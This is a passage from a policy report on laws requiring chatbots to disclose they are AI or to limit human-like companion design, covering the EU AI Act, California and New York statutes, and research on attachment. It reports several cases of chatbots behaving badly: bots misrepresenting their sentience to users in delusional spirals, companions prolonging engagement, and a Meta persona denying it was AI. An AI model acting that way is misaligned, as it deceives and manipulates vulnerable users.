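arose during the personal questions, and the other 0.27 was already there when they began. People started out cooler toward an AI and then warmed to it about 85% as fast. A conversation of 15 minutes can't establish how they would feel after a year, but a label that slows the growth of closeness this little would leave plenty of room for a bond to form.

Attachment may also depend on something other than the quality of each reply. Kirk and colleagues distinguish liking an experience from wanting more of it, and the two can diverge, as in some addictions. In their trial, people felt less understood by the bot over the weeks, and the warm versions lost most of their initial advantage in how engaging people found them, but sadness at parting still rose. An AI label makes people feel less heard, and in this trial a similar feeling faded without weakening the attachment.

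Finally, companion users have chosen a bot, whereas researchers mostly decided what participants in the label experiments received. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) notes that people who often use AI for emotional support tend to lack human support. Rubin and colleagues found that most people prefer human empathy when they can get it, but an isolated user may be comparing the bot's reply with no reply.

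### The case for reminders

An expert panel of the American Psychological Association has encouraged developers to build in such reminders. They might help even people who have been told before, for several reasons.

In UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), researchers who studied reliance on chatbots say that some users don't realise the bots aren't real, and that reminders within the chat could help. If only one in a hundred of Character.AI's monthly users in 2024 didn't realise this, that would still be about 280,000 people. But one clear notice might be enough for them.

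Using a bot can also change how people think of it, even if they never come to believe it is human. By the end of the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who had talked to the warm versions saw the AI as relatively more of a friend and less of a tool, and four weeks of use had shifted participants' beliefs about whether AI is conscious. Laestadius told Kokal that people can know a bot isn't human and still feel that it is a bit sentient. For systems that encourage people to confide, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) recommends telling users that the bot is not a person and also that it has no feelings.

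People who are losing touch with reality have a more urgent need to understand what a chatbot is. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the conversations of 19 people whose delusions had grown while they talked to chatbots. All 19 treated the bot as a person and received messages in which it misrepresented its sentience or abilities, and 15 expressed romantic interest in it. The study recommends stopping bots from sending such messages, which would help more than a periodic reminder that the bot then contradicts. It also reports that many of these users went through repeated crises, and that giving out crisis-line numbers may not work for everyone. A standard reminder might be as easy to ignore as those numbers.

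Children may need reminders more than adults do. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed accounts of teenagers' use of companion bots. The accounts described comfort and a chance to explore identity, but also dependence, disruption at school and bots taking the place of other people. The study calls for limits on the relationship and help disengaging from it. Teenagers can become dependent on a bot without being confused about what it is, so a reminder would address only part of the problem.

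A reminder also interrupts the conversation, which might help whatever the wording, since intensive use predicts continued use and companion bots tend to remove the natural pauses at which a person might stop. Users in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) said that their companions ended every turn with another question, and one bot followed a moment of comfort with "I've got all the time for you." But "You have been chatting for three hours" would interrupt just as well without telling a lonely person that their friend isn't human. Any message that appears only after hours of continuous chat would also miss many users. Participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues grew more attached in conversations of ten minutes or less.

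Laestadius doesn't want bots to hide what they are, and in the same interview with Kokal calls for a ban on bots that lie about their status and on marketing that leaves it unclear. Disclosure on request would fit this position well.

### The missing trial

Nobody appears to have published a randomised trial in 2025 or 2026 of reminders that a companion chatbot is not human. So there are no results on the reminders' wording, timing or harm to help judge the laws or the objections to them.

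The closest study, *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026), tested warnings about particular replies. Its browser extension sends each exchange with ChatGPT or Claude to a second AI model, which checks for 14 kinds of problem, including "anthropomorphizing", when the bot presents itself or another AI as having human-like feelings, relationships or experiences. A small coloured label then appears under the reply, and users can click it for an explanation.

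Forty-five Americans who used chatbots for at least an hour a day ran the extension for two weeks. It recorded problems silently in the first week and displayed them in the second, when it flagged 44% of replies. Nearly all participants said they had become more aware of possible harms, but their behaviour didn't clearly change. However, one participant said that after noticing how often the bot flattered, "I stopped putting so much emotion into my responses and prompts."

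This is weak evidence about reminders in either direction. Everyone saw the warnings in the same order, so other differences between the two weeks could have affected the results. The researchers also paid participants to rate the warnings, which must have made them read the warnings more carefully. And a warning that responds to what the bot has just said gives users new information, unlike a fixed sentence that repeats what they have already been told.

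Laestadius attributes the lack of trials to the difficulty of studying people in emotional crisis. Such a crisis is hard to reproduce in a laboratory, and an ethics board would hesitate to put these people at risk. The experiments described here mostly avoided them (Kleinert and colleagues, for example, excluded anyone with mental health problems), so the results may not apply to the users Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry about most.

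A trial with ordinary adults is feasible, since 89% of participants completed the month-long study by Kirk and colleagues. Researchers could separate the effects of interrupting, reminding and correcting by giving one group no message, another a suggestion to take a break, a third a reminder that the bot is not human, and a fourth the same reminder with a statement that it has no feelings. They could then compare attachment, confiding and distress across the groups.

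Such a trial could still miss a rare but severe harm. If a reminder caused a severe reaction in one user in a thousand, a group of a thousand people would have more than a one-in-three chance of including no cases, while a service with 28 million users could expect 28,000 cases. Only the companies have records on that scale. Laestadius would like them to open their data to outside researchers and commit in advance to publishing the findings, whatever they are.

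## Laws that require a notice: California's bot law and the EU AI Act

Most users of companion bots know that they are talking to a bot. California's BOT Act and Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act are mainly for people who don't. The California law has prohibited certain deceptive uses of bots since July 2019. The EU provision, which has applied since August 2026, requires a notice from almost any bot that talks to the public.

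### What the BOT Act prohibits

The main provision of California's Bolstering Online Transparency (BOT) law, as reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, makes it unlawful to use a bot to communicate online with a person in California only if three conditions are all met. Whoever uses the bot must intend to mislead the other person about its artificial identity. They must do so in order to knowingly deceive that person about the content of the communication. And they must be using that deception to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote in an election.

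California's bot law defines a bot as an online account whose actions or posts are all, or nearly all, automated. Akin Gump's *California’s New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019) gives a spam Twitter account as an example. The user of the bot can be an individual, a company or a public body. The law's threshold of ten million monthly American visitors only determines what counts as an "online platform", as the definitions in the California Legislature's *Bots* (2025) show. The prohibition applies to bots used "online", which includes a small shop's website.

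These conditions exclude most of the bots described so far. The loan bot is excluded because it made phone calls, and "online" covers only public-facing websites and apps. Even on a website, a seller whose bot passed for human but described the loan accurately could argue that it had deceived nobody about the content. The University of Zurich's bots on Reddit invented life stories, but they weren't selling anything or seeking votes in an election. A bot that poses as a match on a dating site does neither, unless it goes on to sell something.

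Another California law covers some automated phone calls. The caller must use a natural voice to introduce the call, ask whether the person agrees to hear a recorded message, and tell them if the recording uses an artificial voice. These rules suit a recording better than a bot that generates its replies during the call.

A person who discloses that the bot is a bot is not liable under the BOT Act. The disclosure must be clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform, but the Act doesn't say when it must be made. A seller could try to disclose only at the end of the conversation, though a court might decide that a notice after the purchase was not reasonably designed to inform. A properly labeled bot could even give false information about the product without breaking this law, though its user could still be liable under other laws, as the legal services company Epiq points out.

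### Why the Act is so narrow

According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Bots* (2018), the first draft went further and would have covered any undisclosed bot intended to mislead, whatever the purpose. Platforms would have had to let users report such bots, respond quickly to those reports and regularly report to the state's Attorney General. Legislators dropped these platform duties, including a 72-hour limit for investigating each user's report.

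Free speech was one reason for caution. According to *Bots*, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a 2025 bill, the committee had raised several constitutional concerns about the original law. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to the new bill on similar grounds. It argued that a chatbot with pre-written answers delivers the speech of the people who wrote them, so the state needs a good reason to make it add a statement. The committee replied that this argument is weaker for language models, because programmers don't choose the words these models produce.

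Enforcement can also expose people who never used a bot. To prove that an account is automated, an investigator may have to find out who runs it, and may identify a person who wanted to stay anonymous. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) describes this as a common criticism of bot disclosure laws. The criticism is serious if people mistake humans for bots nearly as often as they correctly identify bots, as they did in the group chats described earlier.

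### Whether anyone has enforced it

The BOT Act has no enforcement provision of its own. Perkins Coie's *I Am Robot* (2019) explains that private individuals can't sue under it, but the Attorney General can seek up to $2,500 per violation under California's general unfair competition law. Schwartz (2019) reports that legislators put the cost of enforcement at only tens of thousands of dollars, so they apparently didn't expect much of it. Five years after the Act took effect, *Sleeper Social Bots* (2024) still called the route to enforcement unclear.

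There appears to be no public record of a case under California's bot law. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Bots* (2025), which reviews the law in order to strengthen it, doesn't mention one either. The more likely explanations are that a prosecutor has to prove two separate points about what the bot's user intended, and that people who never notice a bot don't complain about it. It is also possible, though less likely, that companies simply comply.

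The 2025 bill, AB 410, would have removed the need to prove intent. It would have required any bot that a reasonable person could take for human to disclose in its first message that it was a bot and to answer truthfully when asked, with a penalty of $1,000 per violation. Microsoft supported the bill and the Assembly passed it 77 to 2, but a committee shelved it in August 2025.

### Who must inform whom under Article 50(1)

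The European rule applies whatever the bot is for, even if there is no bad intent. It covers providers, meaning those who develop an AI system, or have one developed, and offer or use it under their own name. They must design the system so that people are informed that they are interacting with AI. The duty also applies to providers outside the EU if people in the EU use the system's output. Because regulators deal with the provider, they don't need to identify whoever is using the bot.

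The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published in final form two weeks before the rule took effect, explain how the Commission interprets the rule. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means, but national authorities will presumably start from them.

Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act covers only AI systems that exchange information with people directly. Simple rule-based replies don't count, so ELIZA would probably be exempt, whereas California's definition requires only that an account be automated. A company doesn't have to give notice when a human agent uses AI to draft answers, but it can't avoid the duty just because an employee could step in. If a bot and staff share a chat window, customers must be told which replies come from AI, unless a person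 has properly reviewed and sent them. The article doesn't require telling customers that a human may be reading, though customers in the shared-window experiments needed that notice too.

Bots that act for someone, such as by booking a table or negotiating a price, must disclose that they are AI and whom they represent. The person who needs this notice often isn't the one who chose the bot. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) gives the example of someone who receives an email from another person's AI agent and may not realise that an AI sent it.

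Bots used in criminal investigations are exempt, so police can run one undercover, but a police chatbot that takes crime reports from the public must still disclose that it is a bot. Systems built only for research are also exempt. The guidelines give the example of a study of whether people can tell a spoken bot from a human, so experiments like those in this report can continue.

### When and how

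The notice must come no later than the start of the first interaction, so a bot can't wait until it has made its pitch. Providers can choose the form. The European Commission suggests a banner or opening message in a chat and a spoken statement at the start of a call, such as "This is an AI-powered assistant". It lists several things that are not enough by themselves:

- a clause in the terms and conditions, or a web address
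- a watermark that only software can read
- a distinctive tone on a phone call
- a vague word such as "assistant"
- a general statement such as "Services on this website use AI"

By this standard, the ambiguous introduction that the truck drivers' bot gave would be a doubtful case.

One prominent notice is usually enough, but the guidelines say reminders are likely to be necessary in riskier settings, such as financial advice, conversations with children and companion apps. Providers must also make sure a bot says it is a bot whenever someone asks or seems confused about it. Few of the models tested on disclosure would have met this requirement.

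Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could pay up to €60 million, and a small firm with €10 million up to €300,000. National authorities handle most enforcement, and anyone affected can complain to them. The European Commission's AI Office is responsible for some systems, including those whose provider also makes the underlying model. Bots already on the market got no grace period for this duty. Four days after the rule took effect, Denmark had not yet appointed a supervisor, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026).

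### What counts as obvious

No notice is necessary if the provider can show that the use of AI is obvious, given the circumstances, to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". This person is an average member of the audience likely to encounter the bot, so the standard differs between a tool for engineers and a public website. The guidelines interpret the exception narrowly, limiting it to cases with "almost no doubt left".

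| Obvious, so no notice needed | Not obvious, so notice needed |
|---|---|
| Coding assistant open only to professional developers | Helpdesk chatbot whose replies people may take for human ones |
| AI in a home appliance that only helps to run it | Robotic pet that closely resembles a real animal |
| Computer-controlled character in a single-player game | Realistic human avatar in virtual reality |

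The other obvious cases are assistants for trained employees and diagnostic tools for trained health professionals. If children, elderly people or people with disabilities may use the bot, it has to be obvious to them too that it is a bot. This rules out many bots that an average adult would recognise at once.

### Three bots

On the wording of the law alone, the provider of a well-known assistant on its own website has a good case for the exception. People usually go to such a site because they want to use an AI system, and nearly everyone in the political chat experiment recognised a chatbot without a label. But anyone can open the site, including a child, and under the guidelines the web address doesn't count as a notice. A provider that relied on the exception would need a court to read it more broadly than the Commission does, and would gain little by winning, since adding a line of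 text above the chat takes almost no effort. In early 2025, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Google's Gemini disclosed that it was AI before use, while ChatGPT displayed only a reminder that its answers might be inaccurate. Such a reminder probably wouldn't be enough in the EU now.

A voice agent that answers a company's phone is a much easier case. Callers have little besides the voice to go on, and a human-sounding voice makes it less obvious that they are talking to a machine, so the agent has to say what it is at the start of the call. A robotic voice would help the provider argue that no notice is needed, but some callers will be elderly, so leaving it out would be unwise.

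It is harder to judge whether a companion with a human name and face is obviously artificial. Users chose the app, and most of them know it is an AI. But the guidelines treat a human profile picture as making a bot less obviously artificial. They also list AI companions among the systems the rule covers and among those likely to need reminders. EU consumer law may also require the company to disclose the AI before the customer signs up, even if it is obvious.

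A label also doesn't help much if the companion contradicts it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes *WIRED* magazine's test of Max, a Meta chatbot modelled on the chef Roy Choi. The screen said that AI generated the messages, but when asked whether it was an AI, Max replied, "I'm the real deal, baby!" The label might well protect Meta under the BOT Act even if Max were selling something, but the denial alone would be a failure under the European guidelines.

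So all three need a notice if the Commission is right, but only the voice agent is likely to reach many people who learn something from the notice.

### A standard that moves

As bots become more natural, fewer of them are obviously artificial, so more of them need a notice. People recognised the video avatars of early 2026 almost immediately, but were much worse at spotting Tavus's newer model. A provider could have argued in early 2026 that its avatar was obviously artificial and lost that argument by October, without any change in the law.

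Public familiarity could have the opposite effect. If callers came to assume that AI answers every company's phone, a provider might claim that a notice would tell them nothing. The guidelines address this argument, saying that knowing bots exist doesn't mean people recognise one when they meet it. The Turing tests support the Commission, since people who often used chatbots were not reliably better at spotting them. Even a caller who thinks the voice is probably AI still has some doubt. Familiarity is therefore likely to narrow the duty mainly where the setting makes the bot obvious, as on an assistant's own site, and less where people have only the conversation to judge by.

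If notices become common, people may come to expect them and mistake a bot that gives none for a person. An exception for obvious bots would then be harder to justify than it was when few bots gave notice.

### Obvious to people who are attached anyway

The exception in Article 50(1) depends on what people know, so it can apply to someone who is deeply attached to a bot. The Commission gives the example of a game character. The provider owes no notice to a player who knows that no other person is in the game, even if the player spends months on a romance with a computer-controlled character.

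This gap is smaller than it looks, because the player would learn nothing new from a notice. The guidelines do call for reminders where people may form attachments, but the stated reason is the need for "continued user awareness", which the player already has. If the attachment does harm, the remedy has to be something other than telling the player what the character is.

### Judging the laws by their aim

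A defender of these laws can argue that they exist to prevent deception, so it is unfair to blame them for failing to prevent attachment or persuasion. On this view, a notice succeeds once people no longer hold a false belief, whatever they do next. By that standard, the AI label on written policy messages worked very well, since nearly all readers believed it, even though it didn't detectably make the messages less persuasive. Notice laws also don't have to address every harm, because other rules still apply. The European Commission stresses that a bot that gives proper notice may still be illegal under other parts of the AI Act, such as its list of prohibited practices.

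I find this defence convincing for the BOT Act, which concerns nothing except deception.

It fits the European rule less well, because the Commission's stated aims also include reducing manipulation and overreliance and helping people judge how far to trust a bot. Those aims depend on people responding differently once they know they are talking to a bot, so experiments in which they respond as before are evidence against the rule achieving them.

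A notice doesn't always prevent deception. In *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues* (2020), an experiment with persuasive chatbots, some people still took a bot for a human after it had been identified. The paper still calls disclosure necessary, because people who realised they were talking to a bot were more resistant to its personal questions.

### Who complies

The main criticism of notice laws is that deceivers ignore them, while honest companies mostly notify people who already know they are talking to a bot. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection conceded the first point, writing that "bad actors likely would not disclose that they are a bot", but argued that notices from everyone else would teach people how common bots are and make them more vigilant.

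They could also make people less vigilant. Suppose that of 100 callers, 60 are people, 30 are honest companies' bots and 10 are fraudsters' bots. If no bot gives notice, 40% of the callers who say nothing about AI are bots. If the honest companies' bots start to give notice, only 10 of the 70 callers who still say nothing, or 14%, are bots. A listener would be right to think that an unannounced caller is now more likely to be human, but all the bots left in that group are fraudulent. Anyone who assumes that human callers are honest would be easier to cheat. The numbers are invented, and real fraudsters include humans, but the example shows that widespread compliance can help the bots that break the law.

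The criticism overlooks companies that are neither fraudulent nor especially open. The lender in the sales experiment had a real product and a strong commercial reason to hide its bot, and most of its customers didn't know they were talking to one. A company like that may well disclose its bot if it expects a fine, and the notice would inform customers who otherwise wouldn't know. A notice law can do the most good with such companies, but the BOT Act doesn't cover the lender, because the lender used the phone. The Act also has no known record of enforcement, even against sellers it covers. Article 50(1) does reach such companies, through the providers of their bots, but its effect on them will depend on whether national authorities check calls themselves instead of waiting for complaints.

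## Laws that require reminders or limit human-like design

Some American states require more than a single notice. In November 2025 New York began requiring AI companions to remind users repeatedly that they are not talking to a human, and other states followed. By the end of October 2026 California and New York had also enacted laws that limit how a chatbot may talk to a child, even if the child knows it is not human.

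### Three reminder laws

The main versions of the reminder rule are in New York's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025), California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) and Washington State's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026).

| | New York companion law | California SB 243 | Washington HB 2225 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 5 November 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| First notice | All users, at the start, but once a day is enough | Known minors; other users only if a reasonable person would take the bot for human | All users, at the start |
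| Reminders | Every three hours | Every three hours, for known minors | Every three hours, or every hour for minors |
| Wording | The user is not communicating with a human | The bot is artificially generated and not human, and the user should take a break | The bot is artificially generated and not human |
| Private lawsuits | No | Yes | Yes |

New York's starting date appears in a note in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025), and Washington's is in the bill. SB 243 doesn't state a starting date, but the lawyers Eichen and Leong (2026) give it as 1 January 2026 in *Adam's Law*.

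New York's law covers the fewest bots. The New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025) defines an AI companion as a system that simulates a relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A system must do all three to count, so a company could escape the reminder rule by removing the unprompted questions. The law also exempts systems designed and marketed mainly for research or efficiency, so the provider of a general assistant could argue that it doesn't have to give reminders. Yet in the British survey described earlier, most people who used AI for companionship used general assistants.

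California's definition instead depends on whether a bot can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, whatever its maker designed it for. Eichen and Leong expect this to include some general-purpose chatbots. Washington's definition is similar but doesn't mention social needs.

Reminders also serve different purposes under the three laws. New York's governor announced the state's rule under the heading "Interrupt extended use", according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*, but the required message says only that the user is not talking to a human. Only SB 243 requires the reminder to tell the user to take a break. Washington's legislators wrote that companion chatbots may "blur the distinction between human and artificial interaction" for minors, which is a reason to repeat that the chatbot is not human.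 None of the three laws requires a statement that the bot has no feelings.

### How often the reminders appear

The table counts the notices and reminders that each law would require in one day for each of two hypothetical users of an openly artificial companion. One talks to it for three and a half hours without a break, and the other has six 20-minute chats spread over the day.

| | New York | California | Washington |
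|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, one long chat | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Known minor, one long chat | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Adult, six short chats | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Known minor, six short chats | 1 | 1 | 6 |

SB 243 sets no timing for telling minors that they are talking to AI, so the table's figure of once a day is an assumption. The table also counts each short chat as a separate interaction. An adult in California may never see a notice, while an adult in Washington who has short chats through the day would see six and may soon dismiss them without reading them.

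Usage time is a crude way to choose who gets a reminder. In December 2025 China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI services that would require a prompt to pause after two hours of continuous use. The draft would also require a reminder that the bot is AI when the provider noticed signs of dependence. This second reminder would go to fewer people, but the company would have to monitor its users' emotional state. It would also go to some of the people whom Laestadius and Campos-Castillo most fear it could hurt.

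Another rule in Washington's law applies to adults as well as children. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a companion from claiming to be human, including when someone asks, and from producing anything else that "refutes or conflicts with" the notice. This goes further than the truthful answer Gausen and colleagues propose, because a companion that claimed to own two cats would arguably contradict the notice. When tested, models playing companions often failed to admit to being bots, so some operators will have to change their bots to comply.

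### Who can enforce a missing reminder

Only the Attorney General can enforce New York's law, and can seek up to $15,000 a day, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1703 Enforcement*. California lets anyone injured by a violation claim their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Washington sets no such minimum, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026). Users there can recover actual damages, which a court may triple up to $25,000, according to Mondaq's *Washington State Enacts First of Its Kind Chatbot Disclosure Law*.

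California's $1,000 minimum for damages matters because nobody has shown what a reminder achieves. A user in California who never received one would still have to show that its absence caused an injury, but would not have to prove the amount of the damages. A user in Washington would have to prove that amount.

Outsiders can't easily judge whether companies comply. Gausen and colleagues found Character.AI's label in small print in January 2026, two months after New York began to require a "clear and conspicuous" notification. But they work in Britain, and the site may have shown New Yorkers something different.

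### Twelve states

Twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws by September 2026, and *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares them. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii were in force by then, and those of Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. All twelve require some disclosure that the bot is AI and a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Five cover any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction", not only bots that sustain a relationship.

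Ten of the twelve also gave minors extra protection, much of it concerning the bot's behaviour. Washington, for example, requires reasonable measures against eight techniques for drawing minors into an emotional relationship or prolonging one, including imitating a romance and acting lonely or hurt when the child tries to leave. Connecticut goes further and forbids companies to offer minors a companion if they could reasonably foresee that it is capable of certain harmful interactions.

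These rules are based on the idea that a bot can harm a child even when the child knows it is a bot. California's SB 1119 and New York's S9051B extend that idea.

### What California and New York treat as the harm

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) lists 14 things that operators must take reasonable measures to stop a companion from doing with a child. Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B on 28 October. The passed bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), defines 12 kinds of "unsafe AI companion features" and makes it unlawful to provide them to minors. The table groups most of the items by the harm they seem to address.

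| Harm | California SB 1119 | New York S9051B |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs about the bot | Claiming to be human, sentient, conscious or capable of emotion | Suggesting that it is human, alive or has human emotions; deceiving minors about its "non-sentient nature" |
| A simulated relationship | Expressing romantic interest; claiming a special understanding of the child; encouraging reliance for emotional support | Implying a personal or professional relationship; giving personal opinions; asking unprompted questions about feelings |
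| Pressure to keep using it | Excessive praise; discouraging breaks; asking for purchases to maintain the relationship | Flattery; using personal information from earlier sessions; putting engagement above safety |
| Isolation | Discouraging the child from telling an adult about a problem; encouraging the child to hide use | Encouraging secrecy or withdrawal from other people |
| Dangerous content | Encouraging self-harm or drug use; obscene material | Promoting suicide or drug use; sexually explicit material |

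A notice could help only with the harm in the first row, and even then it wouldn't satisfy either law if the bot later claimed to have feelings. Both laws protect a teenager who knows that a "boyfriend" is software as fully as one who doesn't. Hochul described the aim in similar terms, saying that minors would no longer have access to "chatbots that pretend to be their friends, boyfriends and girlfriends", as LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

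California still requires a notice for children, in language suited to them and repeated "periodically" during long conversations, but it no longer relies on the notice to end the conversation. By default, a child can chat for at most one hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change these limits. Under these defaults, a reminder set for three hours would never appear, because the session ends after one.

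S9051B does not require notices, and it may mean that New York's reminder rule seldom applies to children. The reminder rule covers only systems that ask unprompted emotional questions and use remembered information, and S9051B largely bars both with minors. A bot built for children that complied with S9051B would arguably no longer be a companion under the older law, so its operator would not have to give reminders. A bot that also serves adults might still count as a companion, because the definition depends on how the system is designed.

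California may also have no required reminders for children in the first half of 2027. SB 1119 takes effect on 1 January 2027 and deletes SB 243's rules for known minors, including the three-hour reminder. The section with the new notice, the time limits and the 14 restrictions doesn't start until 1 July. Another law could fill the gap, and companies that have already built reminders may leave them on.

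### The case for limiting design

Supporters of the bill S9051B see simulated companionship itself as the danger. *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a fact sheet from the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, says the bill would stop operators from simulating companionship through "personification, emotional engagement" and user data.

Research on companions supports limits on human-like design more than it supports reminders. No one has tested whether a reminder reduces attachment, but the trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests that a warmer, more human-like design increases it, at least in adults. The trial doesn't show that a colder bot would leave teenagers better off. Teenagers also report benefits from companions, and a law that removes the relationship may remove those benefits too.

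A sudden change to a companion could also hurt children who are already attached to it. Such changes have deeply distressed some adult users, and S9051B will require them for minors starting 65 days after the governor signed it. Neither law requires companies to phase the companion out or prepare the child for the loss.

California's law may produce some of the missing evidence, because operators must assess risks before releasing a new companion, and from 2029 the larger ones must publish summaries of independent audits. Opponents had complained about the cost to startups, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1119*. The final law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million from the audits until 2032. New York requires no such assessments.

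### How far the wording reaches

ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, as saying the New York law leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". This ambiguity worries companies.

California prohibits praise that is "disproportionate to the context", so a bot can congratulate a child on a hard sum. New York's S9051B prohibits "flattery or sycophancy" but doesn't specify how much praise is too much. Its ban on posing as a "fictional individual or character" that is human or has human emotions seems to stop a language-tutoring bot from playing a French waiter. California exempts video-game bots that talk only about the game, but S9051B doesn't, so an AI-driven knight that tells a 15-year-old player it is afraid could break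 the law.

New York's memory rule is more troubling. It bars a bot from using what a minor told it about their health in any earlier session. Read literally, the rule would prevent a bot from taking into account suicidal thoughts a child had described the evening before. California's restriction on memory makes an exception for information needed to keep the child safe.

New York also sets a stricter standard. California requires reasonable measures, so a company that has taken them isn't necessarily liable if they fail. New York prohibits features that generate the listed outputs "at any point", with a penalty of up to $25,000 per violation. Suppose a bot flatters children in one of every thousand replies. If a court counted each of those replies as a violation, a million replies would include a thousand violations, and the maximum penalty would be $25 million. A court might instead decide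 that a "design feature" means a regular tendency and not a stray sentence. But no current language model can be guaranteed never to flatter anyone, so a cautious company may make its bot much blander than the legislators intended, or exclude minors.

Only the Attorney General can bring these cases, which limits the risk of opportunistic lawsuits. An earlier version would have let individuals sue, according to BillTrack50. California's SB 1119 does let a child who suffers actual harm sue, but a claim for emotional harm requires "serious emotional distress".

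The two laws also differ on machine consciousness. California bars a bot from claiming to be conscious but leaves it free to say that nobody knows whether it is. New York's law uses the phrase "non-sentient nature", which assumes that bots are not sentient. The law also counts an output as deceptive if it could mislead "credulous and unthinking minors", so even an honest expression of doubt might be risky. The EU standard, by contrast, is based on what would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed person.

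Writing for a technology trade association, Sepe (2026) argued in *CCIA Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379* that such vague definitions would discourage useful AI for young people, and that the bill should protect children under 13 instead of everyone under 18. A lower limit would give older teenagers more freedom, but the bill would no longer protect the age group most likely to have a romance with a chatbot.

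### Age checks and adults' choice

A law that applies only when a company knows a user is a minor gives the company a reason not to find out. SB 243 has this weakness, and Washington's law partly avoids it by also covering bots directed at minors.

Under California's SB 1119 and New York's S9051B, operators don't benefit from not knowing users' ages. In California, they must determine users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. For apps, they will mostly rely on an age bracket supplied by the phone's operating system. That signal may be missing when someone uses a browser. For such cases, the state's proposed rules allow methods such as face scans and government identification, but not a user's own word. New York prohibits the listed features for every user until the operator has checked that the person is an adult. Operators must offer a choice of methods, including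 at least one that either doesn't require government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator, and companies must delete the data afterwards.

So laws written for children also affect adults. A 40-year-old in New York who refuses an age check will get a companion that can't express affection or recall their personal troubles. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected that an earlier version covered every generative AI tool with a text or voice interface, including homework tutors and coding assistants. The final definition is nearly as wide, because it exempts customer service, research and technical tools only if they can't discuss anything else, and few general assistants are that limited.

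The check itself is a serious drawback for some adults. Someone who talks to a companion about their sexuality or a mental illness may not want a record that they used it. Deleting the data reduces this risk, but users have to trust the company to do it.

### Free speech

A reminder law makes a company say something, while a design law stops its product from saying something. American constitutional law can restrict both.

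NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, sued New York on 13 November 2026 over a law that requires mental health warnings on social media. Foster (2026) says in *NetChoice Sues New York* that the law forces services to act as the state's "mouthpieces". A court has already blocked a similar measure in Colorado, according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*.

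A notice that a bot is not human is easier to defend, because American courts are generally more lenient when a state makes a business disclose a plain, uncontroversial fact about its product. SB 243 also makes companies say that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors", which is closer to the disputed warnings. A required statement that the bot has no feelings would probably be harder to defend too, since some people dispute that claim.

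The design limits are more vulnerable to First Amendment challenges because they restrict particular messages, such as a declaration of friendship. Challengers can point out that novels and films also give children characters who claim to have feelings, and that in 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The states can reply that a chatbot, unlike a novel, responds to a child and can learn what keeps that child engaged. Courts also haven't settled whether a language model's replies are anyone's protected speech.

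Courts have recently accepted some limits on what minors can do online. The Supreme Court allowed age verification for pornography sites in 2025, and in June 2026 a federal appeals court ruled in favor of Ohio's law restricting minors on social media. *Netchoice stories*, by Masnick and Gellis, sharply criticizes the Ohio decision as the product of a moral panic.

Another case could affect how New York checks ages under S9051B, which borrows its methods from the state's SAFE for Kids Act. NetChoice has also sued to block that act, according to *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids' online laws* (Dickerson, 2026). But S9051B sets out its own requirements in case the borrowed rules are not in effect, so a defeat for the SAFE for Kids Act wouldn't automatically end S9051B's age checks.

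States can use general consumer protection laws to challenge how a chatbot behaves, even without a chatbot law. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes separate but coordinated cases that eight state attorneys general filed against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. The states accuse the company of breaking consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults. Three of the states, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, have companion chatbot laws that don't take effect until 2027. If the claims about children succeed, OpenAI could be liable for how ChatGPT treated users who never doubted that it was a machine.
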